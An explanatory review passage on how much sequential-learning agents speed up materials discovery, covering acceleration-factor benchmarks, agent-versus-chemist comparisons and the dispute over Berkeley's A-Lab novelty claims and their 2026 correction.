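*Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning* (Rohr, Stein and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the most careful replays. The team, from the Toyota Research Institute and the California Institute of Technology, used four libraries of catalysts whose activity had already been measured. The catalysts are for the oxygen evolution reaction, the half of water splitting that releases oxygen. Each library holds 2,121 metal oxides, covering every combination of up to four metals from a set of six, with proportions varied in steps of 10%. The first set was manganese, iron, cobalt, nickel, lanthanum and cerium.

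An inkjet printer had deposited the ingredients, and a furnace had turned them into oxides at 400 °C. An instrument had then measured each catalyst's overpotential, the extra voltage it needs to run the reaction at a given rate (lower is better). Rohr and colleagues called a catalyst good if it was in the top 1% of its library, or the best 21.

Each simulated agent began with two random measurements and then requested one at a time. It chose the candidate with the highest value of

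λ × predicted activity + (1 − λ) × uncertainty.

The agent only exploits when λ is 1 and only explores when λ is 0. When λ is 0.5, it ranks candidates in the same order as the earlier rule with κ at 1.

The study compared three surrogates on the first library with λ at 0.5. The random forest averaged the predictions of 50 decision trees, each of which sorts the candidates through a series of yes-or-no questions. The Gaussian process fits a smooth curve to the data and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The simplest surrogate was a committee of 40 linear models, each fitted to a random 70% of the data. The study ran every search 50 times from different starting points, because the starting point can change the result a good deal.

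The numbers for random choice in this table follow from having 21 good catalysts among 2,121.

| Goal | Measurements needed by random choice | AF with each surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of finding one good catalyst | About 69 | Forest 3, others below 2 |
| A 90% chance of finding one | About 220 | Forest 2, others 3 to 5 |
| Finding half of the good catalysts | About 1,060 | Forest and Gaussian process above 10 in many runs, linear committee 4 to 6 |
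| Finding 90% of them | About 1,910 | Much the same as for half |

It is hard for an agent to save many experiments when the goal is a single good catalyst, because random choice will probably find one within 69 measurements and the agent may need 10 to 40 before its surrogate model is useful. An agent can save more when the goal is to find nearly all the good catalysts, because random choice has to measure most of the library. The random forest and the Gaussian process typically found 80% of the good catalysts within about 100 measurements. Random choice would need almost 1,700, which gives an acceleration factor (AF) of about 17. The largest speed-up in the study was about 20, and Rohr and colleagues treat this as the upper limit for the methods they tried.

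They then ran the random forest on all four libraries with four values of λ. As long as the rule gave some weight to predicted activity, the AF was between 1 and 10 for finding one good catalyst and usually between 3 and 10 for finding all of them. The advantage peaked at around 100 measurements. This fits the later finding of Adesiji and colleagues, which implies a peak between 60 and 120 measurements for six variables.

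The third goal was a model that could predict the activity of every catalyst not yet measured, and the agents mostly did worse at this than random choice. The purely exploring agent did better only after 300 to more than 1,000 measurements, depending on the library, and by then it had measured a large part of the list. Agents that gave any weight to predicted activity produced worse models than random choice at every budget. This limitation is important because a chemist who wants to understand why some catalysts work also needs to know about the bad ones.

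Rohr and colleagues report some acceleration factors well below 0.05, the value at which an agent needs 20 times as many experiments as random choice. A badly chosen agent can therefore slow the search at least as much as a good one speeds it up.

### Why an agent can be slower than chance

The surrogate model has almost no data to learn from at the start. In Rohr and colleagues' test, the linear committee made no reasonable predictions until it had about 40 measurements, and the Gaussian process needed 30 to 40 before its advantage became dependable. The random forest needed only about ten, so it is a sensible choice when few experiments are possible. An agent with a bad model may do worse than random choice, because it may keep returning to the same poor region instead of spreading its experiments across the search space.

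Adding a bonus for uncertainty doesn't necessarily fix this, since the uncertainty comes from the same weak model. Nair and Foppa (2026), in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science*, suggest that rules without a surrogate model can be better with very little data. Such a rule might pick candidates that are unlike each other.

Too much exploitation hurts performance later in the search. The 21 best catalysts in the first library belong to six different combinations of metals, and an agent that always tests the catalyst it predicts to be best can use up its experiments on one or two of those combinations. Full exploitation was not the best setting for any goal in the study. CAMD's boosted greedy agent stalled for a similar reason.

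Exploitation also distorts the data that the surrogate learns from, a problem Nair and Foppa call active learning bias. The agent's experiments are no longer a fair sample of the search space, so the surrogate may predict well for materials like those already tested and fail elsewhere. Testing its accuracy only on materials similar to those already tested wouldn't reveal the problem.

The remaining cause is a selection rule that doesn't suit the goal. An agent that picks whatever it is most uncertain about will measure many mediocre catalysts, and in the replay it found the good ones more slowly than random choice did. If the aim is an accurate model, picking whatever looks best is also a poor rule, because the agent will measure too few of the weaker catalysts.

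*From orbital analysis to active learning* (2025) compares six rules for choosing the data used to train a model of light-emitting organic molecules. The usual rule, which adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction in order to find extreme values, gave a markedly less accurate model than random choice. Rules that favoured variety did slightly better than random choice. The best one cut the average error from 0.072 to 0.069 eV, a gain smaller than the spread of 0.005 eV that the paper reports for random choice.

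### Comparisons with chemists

Random choice is a convenient baseline because it is easy to simulate and its average performance can be calculated with simple arithmetic. However, Rohr and colleagues point out that chemists rarely choose experiments at random. Nair and Foppa say it is often unclear whether an agent does better than an informed person could by choosing the experiments without one.

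The best evidence that an agent can beat experts comes from a test that Adesiji and colleagues recount. Fifty expert chemists and 50 runs of a Bayesian optimiser each had 100 experiments to improve the yield of an organic reaction, using stored results. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser had overtaken them on average. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. This pattern makes sense, since the chemists started with knowledge the optimiser lacked but made less use of the new results.

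The review also lists two comparisons involving people, which are much less informative. In one, experts took 13 or 14 tries to find the best temperature for a simulated synthesis, and a well-tuned optimiser took ten. This problem has only one variable, so an agent has little room to help. The other compares people with random search on battery electrolytes, so it does not test an agent.

Two studies from 2026 compare skilled people with agents built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. These models are trained on a great deal of chemistry text, so an agent could in principle start with useful background knowledge, as a chemist does.

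The first test comes from the University of Liverpool, where some of the same researchers had built the mobile robotic chemist. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026) compared a team of experts with a language model. Both sides used a robotic system to mix catalysts for making hydrogen from water, with 25 possible ingredients and 160 experiments. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts tried a wider variety of mixtures, and that their best catalyst was more active on average than the best ones from two separate runs of the model. It also reports that the model concentrated on a narrow set of mixtures and made reasoning errors that people found only when they inspected its work.

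The experts spent 34.7 person-hours thinking about the experiments, or about 13 minutes for each one. The model spent about an hour in total, and its experiments went twice as fast. The experts got better results per experiment, but the comparison might have been closer if both sides had had the same number of days.

Möller and colleagues ran the second comparison themselves, on an organic reaction in a flow reactor. Their agent, Óptima, uses a language model to set up and supervise a Bayesian optimiser. The human-directed campaign also used Bayesian optimisation, so the test compared an agent with people at running the optimiser.

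| | Óptima | Human-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield for the same spending on consumables | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Experiments that yielded nothing | 2 | 27 |

Óptima used fewer than half as many experiments as the people did, but it never reached their yield, so this doesn't count as an AF above two. For the same spending on consumables, its best yield was 0.92 times theirs. But the conditions it found wasted less material, and its campaign cost 13% less overall, even though the language model cost more than the chemistry. With only one campaign on each side, the difference in yield could be partly luck.

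A language model complicates these tests because it may choose experiments well from what it has read, without learning anything from the results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu checked for this by shuffling the results before showing them to openly available models working on problems in genetics and molecular design. The models performed no differently, and ordinary statistical methods beat them throughout. Newer models may do better, but shuffling remains a useful control, since an agent that does equally well with shuffled results isn't learning from them.

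Combining a language model with a Bayesian optimiser looks more promising. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), also at Liverpool, found that such hybrids did better than the optimiser alone on a benchmark that included a ten-variable hydrogen-catalyst problem.

### How much faster the whole project goes

An AF counts experiments, and a project involves a lot of other work. Somebody has to define the problem, buy the ingredients, check the product and write up the results. If the experiments take up a fraction f of the project's time, each takes as long as before and the other work stays the same, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

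1 / ((1 − f) + f / AF).

If experiments take half of a project's time and the agent achieves the median AF of 6, the project runs 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/6), or about 1.7, times as fast. An AF of 100 would raise this only to 1.98, and no agent could reach 2 by saving experiments alone. If experiments took 90% of the time, an AF of 6 would make the project four times as fast.

Rohr and colleagues used a printer and furnace that make a whole library of catalysts in one batch, so an agent that measures only 100 of the 2,121 catalysts saves nothing on making them. The factor of 20 applies only to the measurements, and the gain for the whole workflow is smaller.

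The formula also leaves out the work of building the loop. In a 100-day project that spends half its time on experiments, an AF of 6 saves about 42 days. A team that spends six weeks getting the agent and robots to work saves nothing on its first campaign, though it may save time on later ones. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Building Labs* that adapting a self-driving laboratory to a new experiment still takes extensive manual engineering. Adesiji and colleagues note that comparisons often omit the experiments that people run beforehand to develop the system and choose each variable's range. They recommend long campaigns, which spread this work over more results.

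None of the 2026 comparisons fully accounts for set-up time on both sides, but Möller and colleagues report how time was spent once their campaign began. The reactor was in use for 34 of the campaign's 128 hours and idle for the other 94, mostly because of nights and a long stop to prepare hardware. If the idle time had stayed the same, a further sixfold cut in the number of experiments would have sped up the campaign by a factor of less than 1.3.

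## A-Lab, the robot laboratory at Berkeley

People tried to make twelve of the crystals that CAMD predicted, and none formed. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, automates the synthesis. Robots mix, heat and X-ray powders, and software picks another recipe when one fails. A-Lab began operating in February 2023, according to Berkeley Lab's *meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023).

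Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that A-Lab made 36 of 57 target materials in 17 days. They originally counted 41, but lowered the number in an *Author Correction* in January 2026 after other researchers questioned whether the products were correctly identified and whether they were new.

### Choosing the targets

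A program searched the October 2022 version of the Materials Project for compounds of three or more elements that had no entry in the ICSD and were on the hull or less than 0.01 eV per atom above it. People had set it to exclude radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, as well as compounds that are awkward to handle, such as sulfides, or that would require a metal to have an unusual charge. It also excluded any composition found in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a set of recipes taken from more than 24,000 papers. These filters left 432 candidates.

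A-Lab handles its samples in open air, so the next step was to calculate which candidates would remain stable in contact with oxygen, carbon dioxide and water at 600 to 1,100 °C. Of the 146 that passed, people chose 57 whose ingredients were easy to get. Chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of these, but the reports were not in the data that A-Lab used to write recipes.

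These filters probably made the list easier than Toyota's. They excluded palladium and ruthenium, among other elements, and that would have ruled out eight of Toyota's twelve targets. The difference between A-Lab's 36 out of 57 and Toyota's zero out of twelve is therefore weak evidence that robots are better at this chemistry than people.

### From old recipes to a new powder

A recipe for this kind of synthesis is mainly a temperature and a set of precursors, the powders that go into the crucible. The choice of precursors can decide the outcome even when the elements and their proportions are right. Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous and dynamic precursor selection for solid-state materials synthesis* that an oxide of sodium, tellurium and molybdenum made up 94% of the product when they used one molybdenum oxide as a precursor, but that they detected none of it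 when they used another.

A-Lab bases its first recipes for each target, up to five, on a collection of 33,343 published procedures. Szymanski and colleagues give the example of a magnesium nickel phosphate, MgNi(PO₃)₄, in their supplement. The first recipe combined the most common sources of the three elements besides oxygen: magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate. For the second, a model trained on the literature selected BaMg₂(PO₄)₂ as the most similar compound with a different recipe. Chemists make this compound from barium carbonate, magnesium oxide and another ammonium phosphate. The target contains no barium, so another model replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. The other three recipes came from less similar compounds, the last of which was an yttrium molybdenum oxide that has no metal in common with the target.

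Another model predicts a temperature for each recipe. A-Lab uses the average, 900 °C in this case, for all five recipes so that they can share a furnace. This saves furnace time, but the temperature may not suit some of the mixtures.

One robot arm then dispenses the powders and mixes them with ethanol and ceramic balls for nine minutes. The slurry dries in a crucible, and a second arm loads it into one of four furnaces, each with room for eight samples. The furnace stays at its top temperature for four hours. After the sample cools, a machine grinds it by shaking it with a ball. A third arm tips the powder through a mesh onto a holder, flattens it and puts it in the diffractometer for an eight-minute XRD scan. People load the crucibles and precursor bottles, clean the used sample holders and deal with breakdowns.

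A neural network identifies the compounds in each scan. A-Lab trains a new one for every target, using simulated patterns of known compounds made of the same elements. It simulates 200 variations of each compound's pattern to reproduce the effects of flaws in real samples, such as strain and impurities. The target is harder to simulate because A-Lab has only a structure calculated with DFT, and the standard form of DFT overestimates the volume of unit cells by about 4% on average. An error of that size shifts a peak at 30° by about 0.4°. Another set of models corrects the volume, reducing the average error to below 2%.

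A second program checks the network's output by Rietveld refinement. Its makers trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. This was little preparation for a list of targets that covered 33 elements. When the automated fit was poor, people analysed the pattern themselves. If they suspected compositional disorder, they fitted a disordered version of the target and counted a match as a success.

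### After a recipe fails

If no recipe from the literature gives a powder that is more than half target compound, an algorithm called ARROWS3 takes over. It relies on two rules of thumb. Solids usually react two at a time, where their grains touch, and a reaction tends to be slow if its driving force, the energy it releases per atom, is small. A mixture can start with a large driving force and lose most of it by forming another compound on the way to the target.

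ARROWS3 therefore repeats the failed recipes at a temperature 300 °C lower to see which intermediate compounds form. It identifies which pair of powders produced each one and records the reaction in a database it uses for all later targets. It then looks for precursors that should avoid the unhelpful reactions, prioritizing those that leave the largest driving force for the final step. It tests them in steps of 100 °C, up to the temperature of the original recipes. If two sets of precursors give the same intermediates at the low temperature, it continues with only one.

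Szymanski and colleagues call this active learning, although ARROWS3, unlike CAMD's agent, doesn't refit a statistical surrogate model. It relies on observed reactions and on energies from the Materials Project.

The campaign for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, took 13 experiments:

| Experiments | Precursors | Temperature | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Four recipes from the literature | 1,100 °C | Glassy powder with little target |
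| 4 | The same four | 800 °C | Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄ |
| 2 | Two new combinations, E and F | 800 °C | E much as before; F had peaks that matched no known compound |
| 2 | E and F | 900 °C | E little changed; F contained CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ |
| 1 | F | 1,000 °C | 75% target |

The first four recipes all led to calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. From there, the driving force to form the target was only 8 meV per atom (0.008 eV). Combination F, which consisted of calcium oxide, the iron oxide Fe₃O₄ and an ammonium phosphate, took a different route. Its intermediate could react with the remaining calcium oxide:

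2 CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ + CaO → 3 CaFe₂P₂O₉.

The driving force for this step is 77 meV per atom. DFT's average error is about 34 meV, so the figure of 8 meV is very uncertain, but the difference between 8 and 77 is probably real.

ARROWS3 did not predict this route. It proposed E and F because each paired an iron oxide with a phosphate, and it had no reaction data for those pairs, so it could not have predicted that iron phosphate would form. E still produced the usual intermediates. The algorithm helped by no longer repeating a route known to fail and by following up the one mixture that reacted differently.

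### The targets that did not form

A-Lab succeeded with 36 of its 57 targets and did not make 17. XRD was inconclusive for the other four. Only about 30% of the 353 recipes produced their targets, and many of the successful samples contained prominent by-products. Calculated stability showed no clear relation to success among these 57 compounds, all of which were on or very close to the hull.

| Cause of failure | Targets | Details |
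|---|---|---|
| Slow reactions | 11 | The driving force for a necessary step was 50 meV per atom or less |
| Errors in the calculated energies | 3 | The target may not be stable after all |
| Evaporation | 1 | CaCr₂P₂O₉ lost phosphorus during heating |
| Glass formation | 1 | Mo(PO₃)₅ melted and did not crystallise |
| More stable competitors | 1 | Ta₄PbO₁₁ was above the hull from the start |

One of the calculation errors concerns a lanthanum manganese oxide, La₅Mn₅O₁₆. Every attempt to make it produced LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known compound that DFT places 120 meV per atom above the hull. With a realistic energy for LaMnO₃, the hull would have been lower and the target would have been above it. ARROWS3 can't detect such a mistake because it takes the target as given. It ran seven experiments on another of the three, BaGdCrFeO₆, before it ran out of distinct reaction routes.

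For the 11 slow reactions, people tried two standard remedies that A-Lab could not carry out itself. They heated six mixtures to higher temperatures, which produced one target, Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂. They ground the other five products by hand, milled them again and reheated them, which produced Mg₃NiO₄. These two targets had driving forces of only 12 and 11 meV per atom, while three targets with 43 to 50 meV per atom still failed to form cleanly. Driving force was evidently a poor guide to which slow reactions people could complete with these remedies.

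Szymanski and colleagues say that these two compounds would raise the success rate from 63% to 67%, and that also leaving out the three targets with faulty calculations would raise it to 70%. The first adjustment depends on work people did afterwards, and the second removes failures from the count. A-Lab's own success rate is 63%, or 36 of 57 targets.

### What the loop added

The recipes adapted from the literature produced 30 of the 36 successful targets. ARROWS3 improved the yield of nine targets, including six that had started at zero. Without ARROWS3, A-Lab would have made 30 of the 57 targets, or 53%. Most of its success came from choosing targets that were likely to form and from good first recipes, which a robot laboratory with no agent could also have tried.

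The lab tried at most five literature recipes for each of 57 targets, which accounts for no more than 285 of the 353 experiments. The loop must therefore have run at least 68, or more than 11 for each of the six targets it added. The literature recipes took at most 9.5 experiments per successful target. The loop's return is reasonable, since it works only on targets that several recipes have already failed to make, and these should be expected to take more experiments. However, Szymanski and colleagues didn't test another way of using those experiments, such as moving further down the list of similar compounds, so it isn't clear how many of the six a simpler plan would have found.

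The best evidence on this question comes from the earlier test by Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues. They heated 47 combinations of precursors at four temperatures to make a well-known superconductor, yttrium barium copper oxide. Only ten of the 188 experiments gave a product with no detectable impurities. They then used the data to simulate how many experiments each method would have needed to find all ten.

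| Method | Experiments needed to find all ten |
|---|---|
| ARROWS3 | 87 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 164 (average) |
| A plan designed to be as informative as possible | 165 |
| Genetic algorithm | 167 (average) |
| Random choice (calculated from the totals) | About 172 (average) |

ARROWS3 has an acceleration factor of about two over random choice, and the other methods do little better than chance. Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues suspect that the Bayesian optimiser and the genetic algorithm did badly because they treated precursors as unrelated labels, with no information about their contents. ARROWS3 used reaction energies. A little more chemical knowledge would have helped it too. Barium carbonate breaks down in air only at about 1,000 °C, above any temperature in the test, and removing it from the precursor list cut the number of experiments from 87 to 70.

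ARROWS3 did less well, though, at finding a first good recipe, which is all A-Lab needs for each target. Random choice would find its first pure product after about 17 experiments on average, and the informative plan found three within its first 12. ARROWS3 was slower than that plan early on, and three of its ten successes came only between experiments 38 and 43, after it had learned which reactions to avoid. In A-Lab it starts with some advantage, because it already has the results of the literature recipes and the reactions recorded for other targets. Even so, the test gives little reason to think that it finds a first working recipe faster than a simple plan would.

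The loop also helps decide when to stop. For the calcium titanium nickel phosphate CaTiNiP₂O₉, the available precursors and temperatures allowed 72 experiments. A-Lab reduced this to 48 because calcium hydroxide was already known to turn into calcium oxide when heated. It soon found that all the remaining mixtures followed one of two routes, and that both stalled before producing the target. A-Lab failed to make the compound, but it avoided many pointless repeats. Across all the targets, this kind of reasoning cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%.

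### The laboratory in 2026

The Berkeley group has since built a second system, A-Lab GPSS, in a nitrogen-filled glovebox, for materials that air or moisture would ruin. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to look for chlorides that conduct lithium ions, which could serve as solid electrolytes in batteries. The system processed 352 samples in 53 days. People designed 89, and agents built on the language model GPT-5 designed the other 263. The robots handle the synthesis, but people seal each XRD sample under plastic film before it leaves the glovebox, and the conductivity measurements are only partly automated.

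A sample counted as a success if it consisted mostly of the intended crystal structure and its conductivity exceeded 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre. One of the agents' first 75 samples succeeded (1.33%), compared with four of their last 75 (5.33%). If five successes fell at random among 150 samples, at least four would land in the second half nearly one time in five, so the increase is weak evidence that the agents were learning. The study also had no concurrent random or human-directed search for comparison. None of the 77 samples that people designed at the start succeeded, but these were partly a test of the equipment and included random compositions.

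The agents' individual decisions are more persuasive. An early sample containing lithium, manganese and scandium had a conductivity of 0.046, and its XRD pattern suggested that some of the precursors had not reacted at 450 °C. An agent assigned to investigate odd results raised the temperature to 500 °C and then 550 °C. A nearly identical composition reached a conductivity of 0.144, the best of the successes that Fei and colleagues highlight. ARROWS3 could not have made this change in the 2023 experiments, because it never went above the temperature of the original recipes.

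Another promising material, with four metals besides lithium, conducted almost as well, but 15 to 30% of the powder was an impurity from a family of compounds already known to conduct lithium ions quickly. The agents repeatedly tried and failed to remove the impurity without losing the conductivity. The impurity was probably responsible for much of how well the material conducted.

Published figures for the original A-Lab's speed differ widely. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* gives a capacity of up to 200 samples a day with eight furnaces. The 17-day run used four furnaces and averaged 21 samples a day. Reaching 200 with those four would have meant filling and emptying each one more than six times a day, which is impossible with a four-hour hold. Szymanski and colleagues count 2,455 samples in a year and a half, or between four and five a day.

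Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, published in June 2026, reports that the laboratory now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. The article doesn't explain how this was measured. If the figure refers to the number of samples, a rate of 21 a day would mean that a chemist makes one every five days, which seems slow because a chemist can put several crucibles in a furnace at once. The hundredfold figure is more believable for A-Lab's peak capacity than for its average output.

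People still set the direction of the research, improve the machines and get the robots moving again when they stop. Over the year and a half, the average rate of errors that interrupted a task was about 3.9%. Nearly nine in ten of these errors were mechanical, such as an arm failing to pick something up. About one sample in 200 was lost because a crucible broke. An error pauses the affected task until somebody deals with it, while the other stations carry on. At night, a jammed rack, a spill or an empty precursor bottle triggers an e-mail and a Slack message to a graduate student, who can log in remotely, check the cameras and try to fix the problem.

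## The dispute over what A-Lab made

A-Lab's count of 36 targets out of 57 resulted from more than two years of argument. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. People made two more by regrinding or reheating the powders, which brought the total to 43, or 74%. Excluding three targets with faulty calculations raised the success rate to 78%. The paper also said that, to its authors' knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previously reported synthesis.

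Nature published the article on 29 November 2023, and objections began within days. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London who specialises in X-ray crystallography, posted his on X and sent a letter to Nature. In December, VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that Palgrave thought some of A-Lab's calculated diffraction patterns looked nothing like the measured ones, and that some of the "new" compounds were already known. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, then suggested a fuller analysis. Leeman and colleagues published the resulting paper in PRX Energy in March 2024, concluding that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

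The critics did not have the raw measurements, so they used software to trace the published graphs, reconstructed the diffraction patterns and fitted those. They say this was far from ideal and that others could improve on their fits.

### The test for a new material

Leeman and colleagues accuse A-Lab's makers of using a "positive testing strategy", which means looking for signs of the target without seriously trying to explain the data in other ways. They argue that an analyst has to rule out known compounds before inferring a new one. These include any that could realistically form under the conditions used, as well as likely contaminants. If the target is an ordered version of a known disordered material, they say the analyst should fit both structures and look closely at the peaks where the two differ.

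An overall fit score can't replace this comparison. A slightly wrong peak shape may worsen the score as much as a peak that the model misses, but the missed peak is much more serious because it may mean that the powder contains another compound. If a small peak that the ordered structure requires is absent, the score may hardly change, but the absence can rule that structure out. According to the supplement to Szymanski and colleagues' paper, A-Lab's refinement program had learned by trial and error to reduce this kind of score, so it wasn't trained to treat any peak as more important than another.

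The critics also object to A-Lab's standard of purity. A-Lab stopped improving a recipe once the target made up more than half of the powder, but chemists normally want a nearly pure sample before they announce a new compound. Seven of the 41 claimed successes didn't reach even that threshold. Without them, A-Lab made 34 of 58 targets, or 59%, by its own stopping rule.

### Four kinds of error

The remaining 34 compounds and the two that people finished make up the 36 "successes" in the critics' main table. Leeman and colleagues looked for four kinds of error in these 36. (The 2026 correction also has a total of 36, but its list is different.)

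| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits so badly that it proves nothing | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| The fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| The prediction is an ordered version of a known disordered compound, with no evidence of the order | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The compound was identified correctly but is already in the ICSD | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

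Of the 36 compounds, 35 have at least one error, and many have more than one. Twenty-four lack evidence of order. Another eight don't have that problem but have bad fits, and the remaining three were already known.

For the barium compound in the first row, A-Lab's calculated pattern left several strong peaks unexplained. The critics accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances. Two were unreacted ingredients, tin oxide and zirconium oxide. The others were a barium tin oxide (44% of the powder by weight) and a barium oxide in which tin and zirconium share sites at random (21%).

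The second error was changing the prediction after the experiment. A-Lab's makers disclosed in their methods that they sometimes fitted a disordered structure instead of the predicted ordered one. The critics object that the disordered version was usually a known compound, so a better fit to it was evidence that A-Lab had not made something new.

The only compound with no reported error is CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate that A-Lab reached after 13 experiments. Leeman and colleagues found the diffraction evidence convincing and could find no match in the ICSD, which A-Lab had used to judge novelty. They still didn't count it as a discovery, because mineralogists had described the same compound in 2023 as a natural mineral, crocobelonite. That description appeared after the Berkeley group had submitted its article, so the group could hardly have considered it when choosing targets. By the usual rule,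 though, a material is new only if nobody has published it before. The mineral is good evidence for the stability calculations, since they identified a compound that turned out to exist in nature.

The critics accept two other identifications, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, despite poor fits, partly because both compounds were already known. By their count, A-Lab correctly made three of its 58 targets, or 5%, and discovered no new materials.

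### A nickel oxide with a missing peak

Mg₃NiO₄ is a good example because its diffraction pattern can distinguish between the competing explanations. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the table-salt structure, and chemists already knew that they form a solid solution. The predicted compound has the same grid, with magnesium and nickel in a regular arrangement.

The edge of the cubic unit cell is 4.2140 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide. Leeman and colleagues took the sample's value, 4.2031, from A-Lab's structure file. If the length changes in proportion to composition, the share of nickel among the metal atoms is

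(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) = 0.0109 / 0.0422 ≈ 0.26.

The recipe contained one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, or 25% nickel, so the sample's cell is the size expected of a solid solution with that recipe. The agreement is probably a little lucky, because the critics also cite a published cell length of 4.1889 for the half-nickel version, and the same calculation gives 59% nickel for it instead of 50%.

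Cell length alone can't show whether the metals are ordered, since an ordered crystal with the same ingredients could have a cell of about the same length. Only the ordered structure should produce a peak near 21.1°, and that peak should be easy to see because a nickel ion has many more electrons (26) than a magnesium ion (10). A-Lab's pattern doesn't have the peak. The structure file that the Berkeley group supplied for this compound also has the metals disordered, although the group claimed in the article to have made the ordered target.

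This outcome was fairly predictable. Random mixing in these proportions adds about 0.048 meV per kelvin of entropy for each metal atom. At the furnace temperature of 1,000 °C (1,273 kelvin), that lowers the free energy by 62 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom counting oxygen. The ordered crystal would therefore be the stable form only if its energy were more than 31 meV per atom below the random arrangement's. A-Lab's calculated driving force for making the ordered crystal from the two oxides was 11 meV per atom.

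Szymanski and colleagues list an earlier report of the material in their corrected supplement. In 1992, two researchers described a series of magnesium nickel oxides with between 6% and 86% nickel, whose unit cell length changed linearly with composition. The nickel content of A-Lab's product falls within that range.

### An ancient pigment

Five of the claimed compounds are oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal (iron, indium, hafnium, tin or zirconium). They are pyrochlores, a family of crystals with two kinds of metal site. Lead occupies one kind, and antimony shares the other with the third metal. The Materials Project predicted that antimony and the third metal would occupy separate positions. Chemists had made all five combinations in 1985 and 1986 and reported that the two metals were mixed at random.

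Leeman and colleagues compared the cell lengths in A-Lab's files with those of the older compounds. Four of the five agree to within 0.3%, and the tin compound agrees to within about 0.5%. The disordered structures also fitted the diffraction patterns. The fit for the tin compound included some leftover tin oxide.

XRD is much less decisive here than it was for nickel and magnesium. Indium, tin and antimony ions all have 46 electrons in these crystals, so X-rays barely distinguish them. The calculated patterns of the ordered and disordered tin compounds are almost identical. A-Lab's sample could in principle have been ordered, but nobody could have known that from the data, which a known compound fitted just as well. Iron has half as many electrons as antimony in these crystals, so order should be easier to detect in the iron compound, but the disordered structure fitted that sample too.

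The best-known member of this family is the pigment Naples Yellow, a lead antimony oxide. The ancient Egyptians used versions of it, including some that contained tin, and later civilisations lost and rediscovered the recipe several times. The critics say A-Lab rediscovered it too.

### Replies from Berkeley

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, answered Palgrave's first objections on LinkedIn in December 2023, presenting additional data and arguing that A-Lab had made the reported compounds. In the post, as quoted by Chemistry World (2024), he conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not to compare it with the best or even the average human analyst.

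This is a fair defence of publishing an imperfect automated analysis, but it doesn't support the claim to novelty. If a self-driving laboratory misidentifies its products, its results don't show that it can discover anything. According to VentureBeat, the new evidence supported A-Lab's success in making compounds with the right ingredients. But a mixture of known compounds or a disordered version of the target can also contain the right elements in the right proportions.

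The group also argued that A-Lab offers a quick way to prove that a substance can be made, after which chemists can improve the synthesis and study the material properly. Leeman and colleagues reject this as well, arguing that the data for at least 40 of the 43 compounds suggest the predicted material did not form.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not part of the dispute, told Chemistry World that the approach was "very interesting" and deserved a prominent journal, but agreed with the main criticism. In an inorganic solid, one element can replace another without changing the structure, and A-Lab's software had treated such substituted variants as new compounds. Latturner said that until software can handle this, a knowledgeable person needs to check what the robots have made.

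### The correction of January 2026

Nature published an author correction on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after the original article. In it, Szymanski and colleagues say readers had misunderstood their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed "novel" from the title.

That explanation matches only part of the original wording. The 2023 article described all its targets as new to the lab, meaning absent from the data used to write recipes. But the same sentence also claimed that 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports, which is a claim about the scientific literature as a whole. Elsewhere, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that the targets "have no experimental reports". The corrected version says only that A-Lab "is given" no such reports, and acknowledges that many of the targets, or close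 relatives of them, have appeared in the literature.

The group also refitted the diffraction patterns by hand. For each claimed success, they checked whether any known compound other than the target could produce the peaks and, if so, which fitted better. This is much closer to the test the critics had asked for. Szymanski and colleagues report that for 36 compounds they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. In four cases they could not tell the target from other known compounds using XRD alone. They dropped one more compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been included in A-Lab's training data by mistake and so wasn't new even to the platform. Reviewers assessed the new fits before Nature published the correction.

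| | Original article, 2023 | Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | Corrected article, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Made by A-Lab alone | 41 | 2 | 36 |
| Total with human help | 43 | 3 | 38 |
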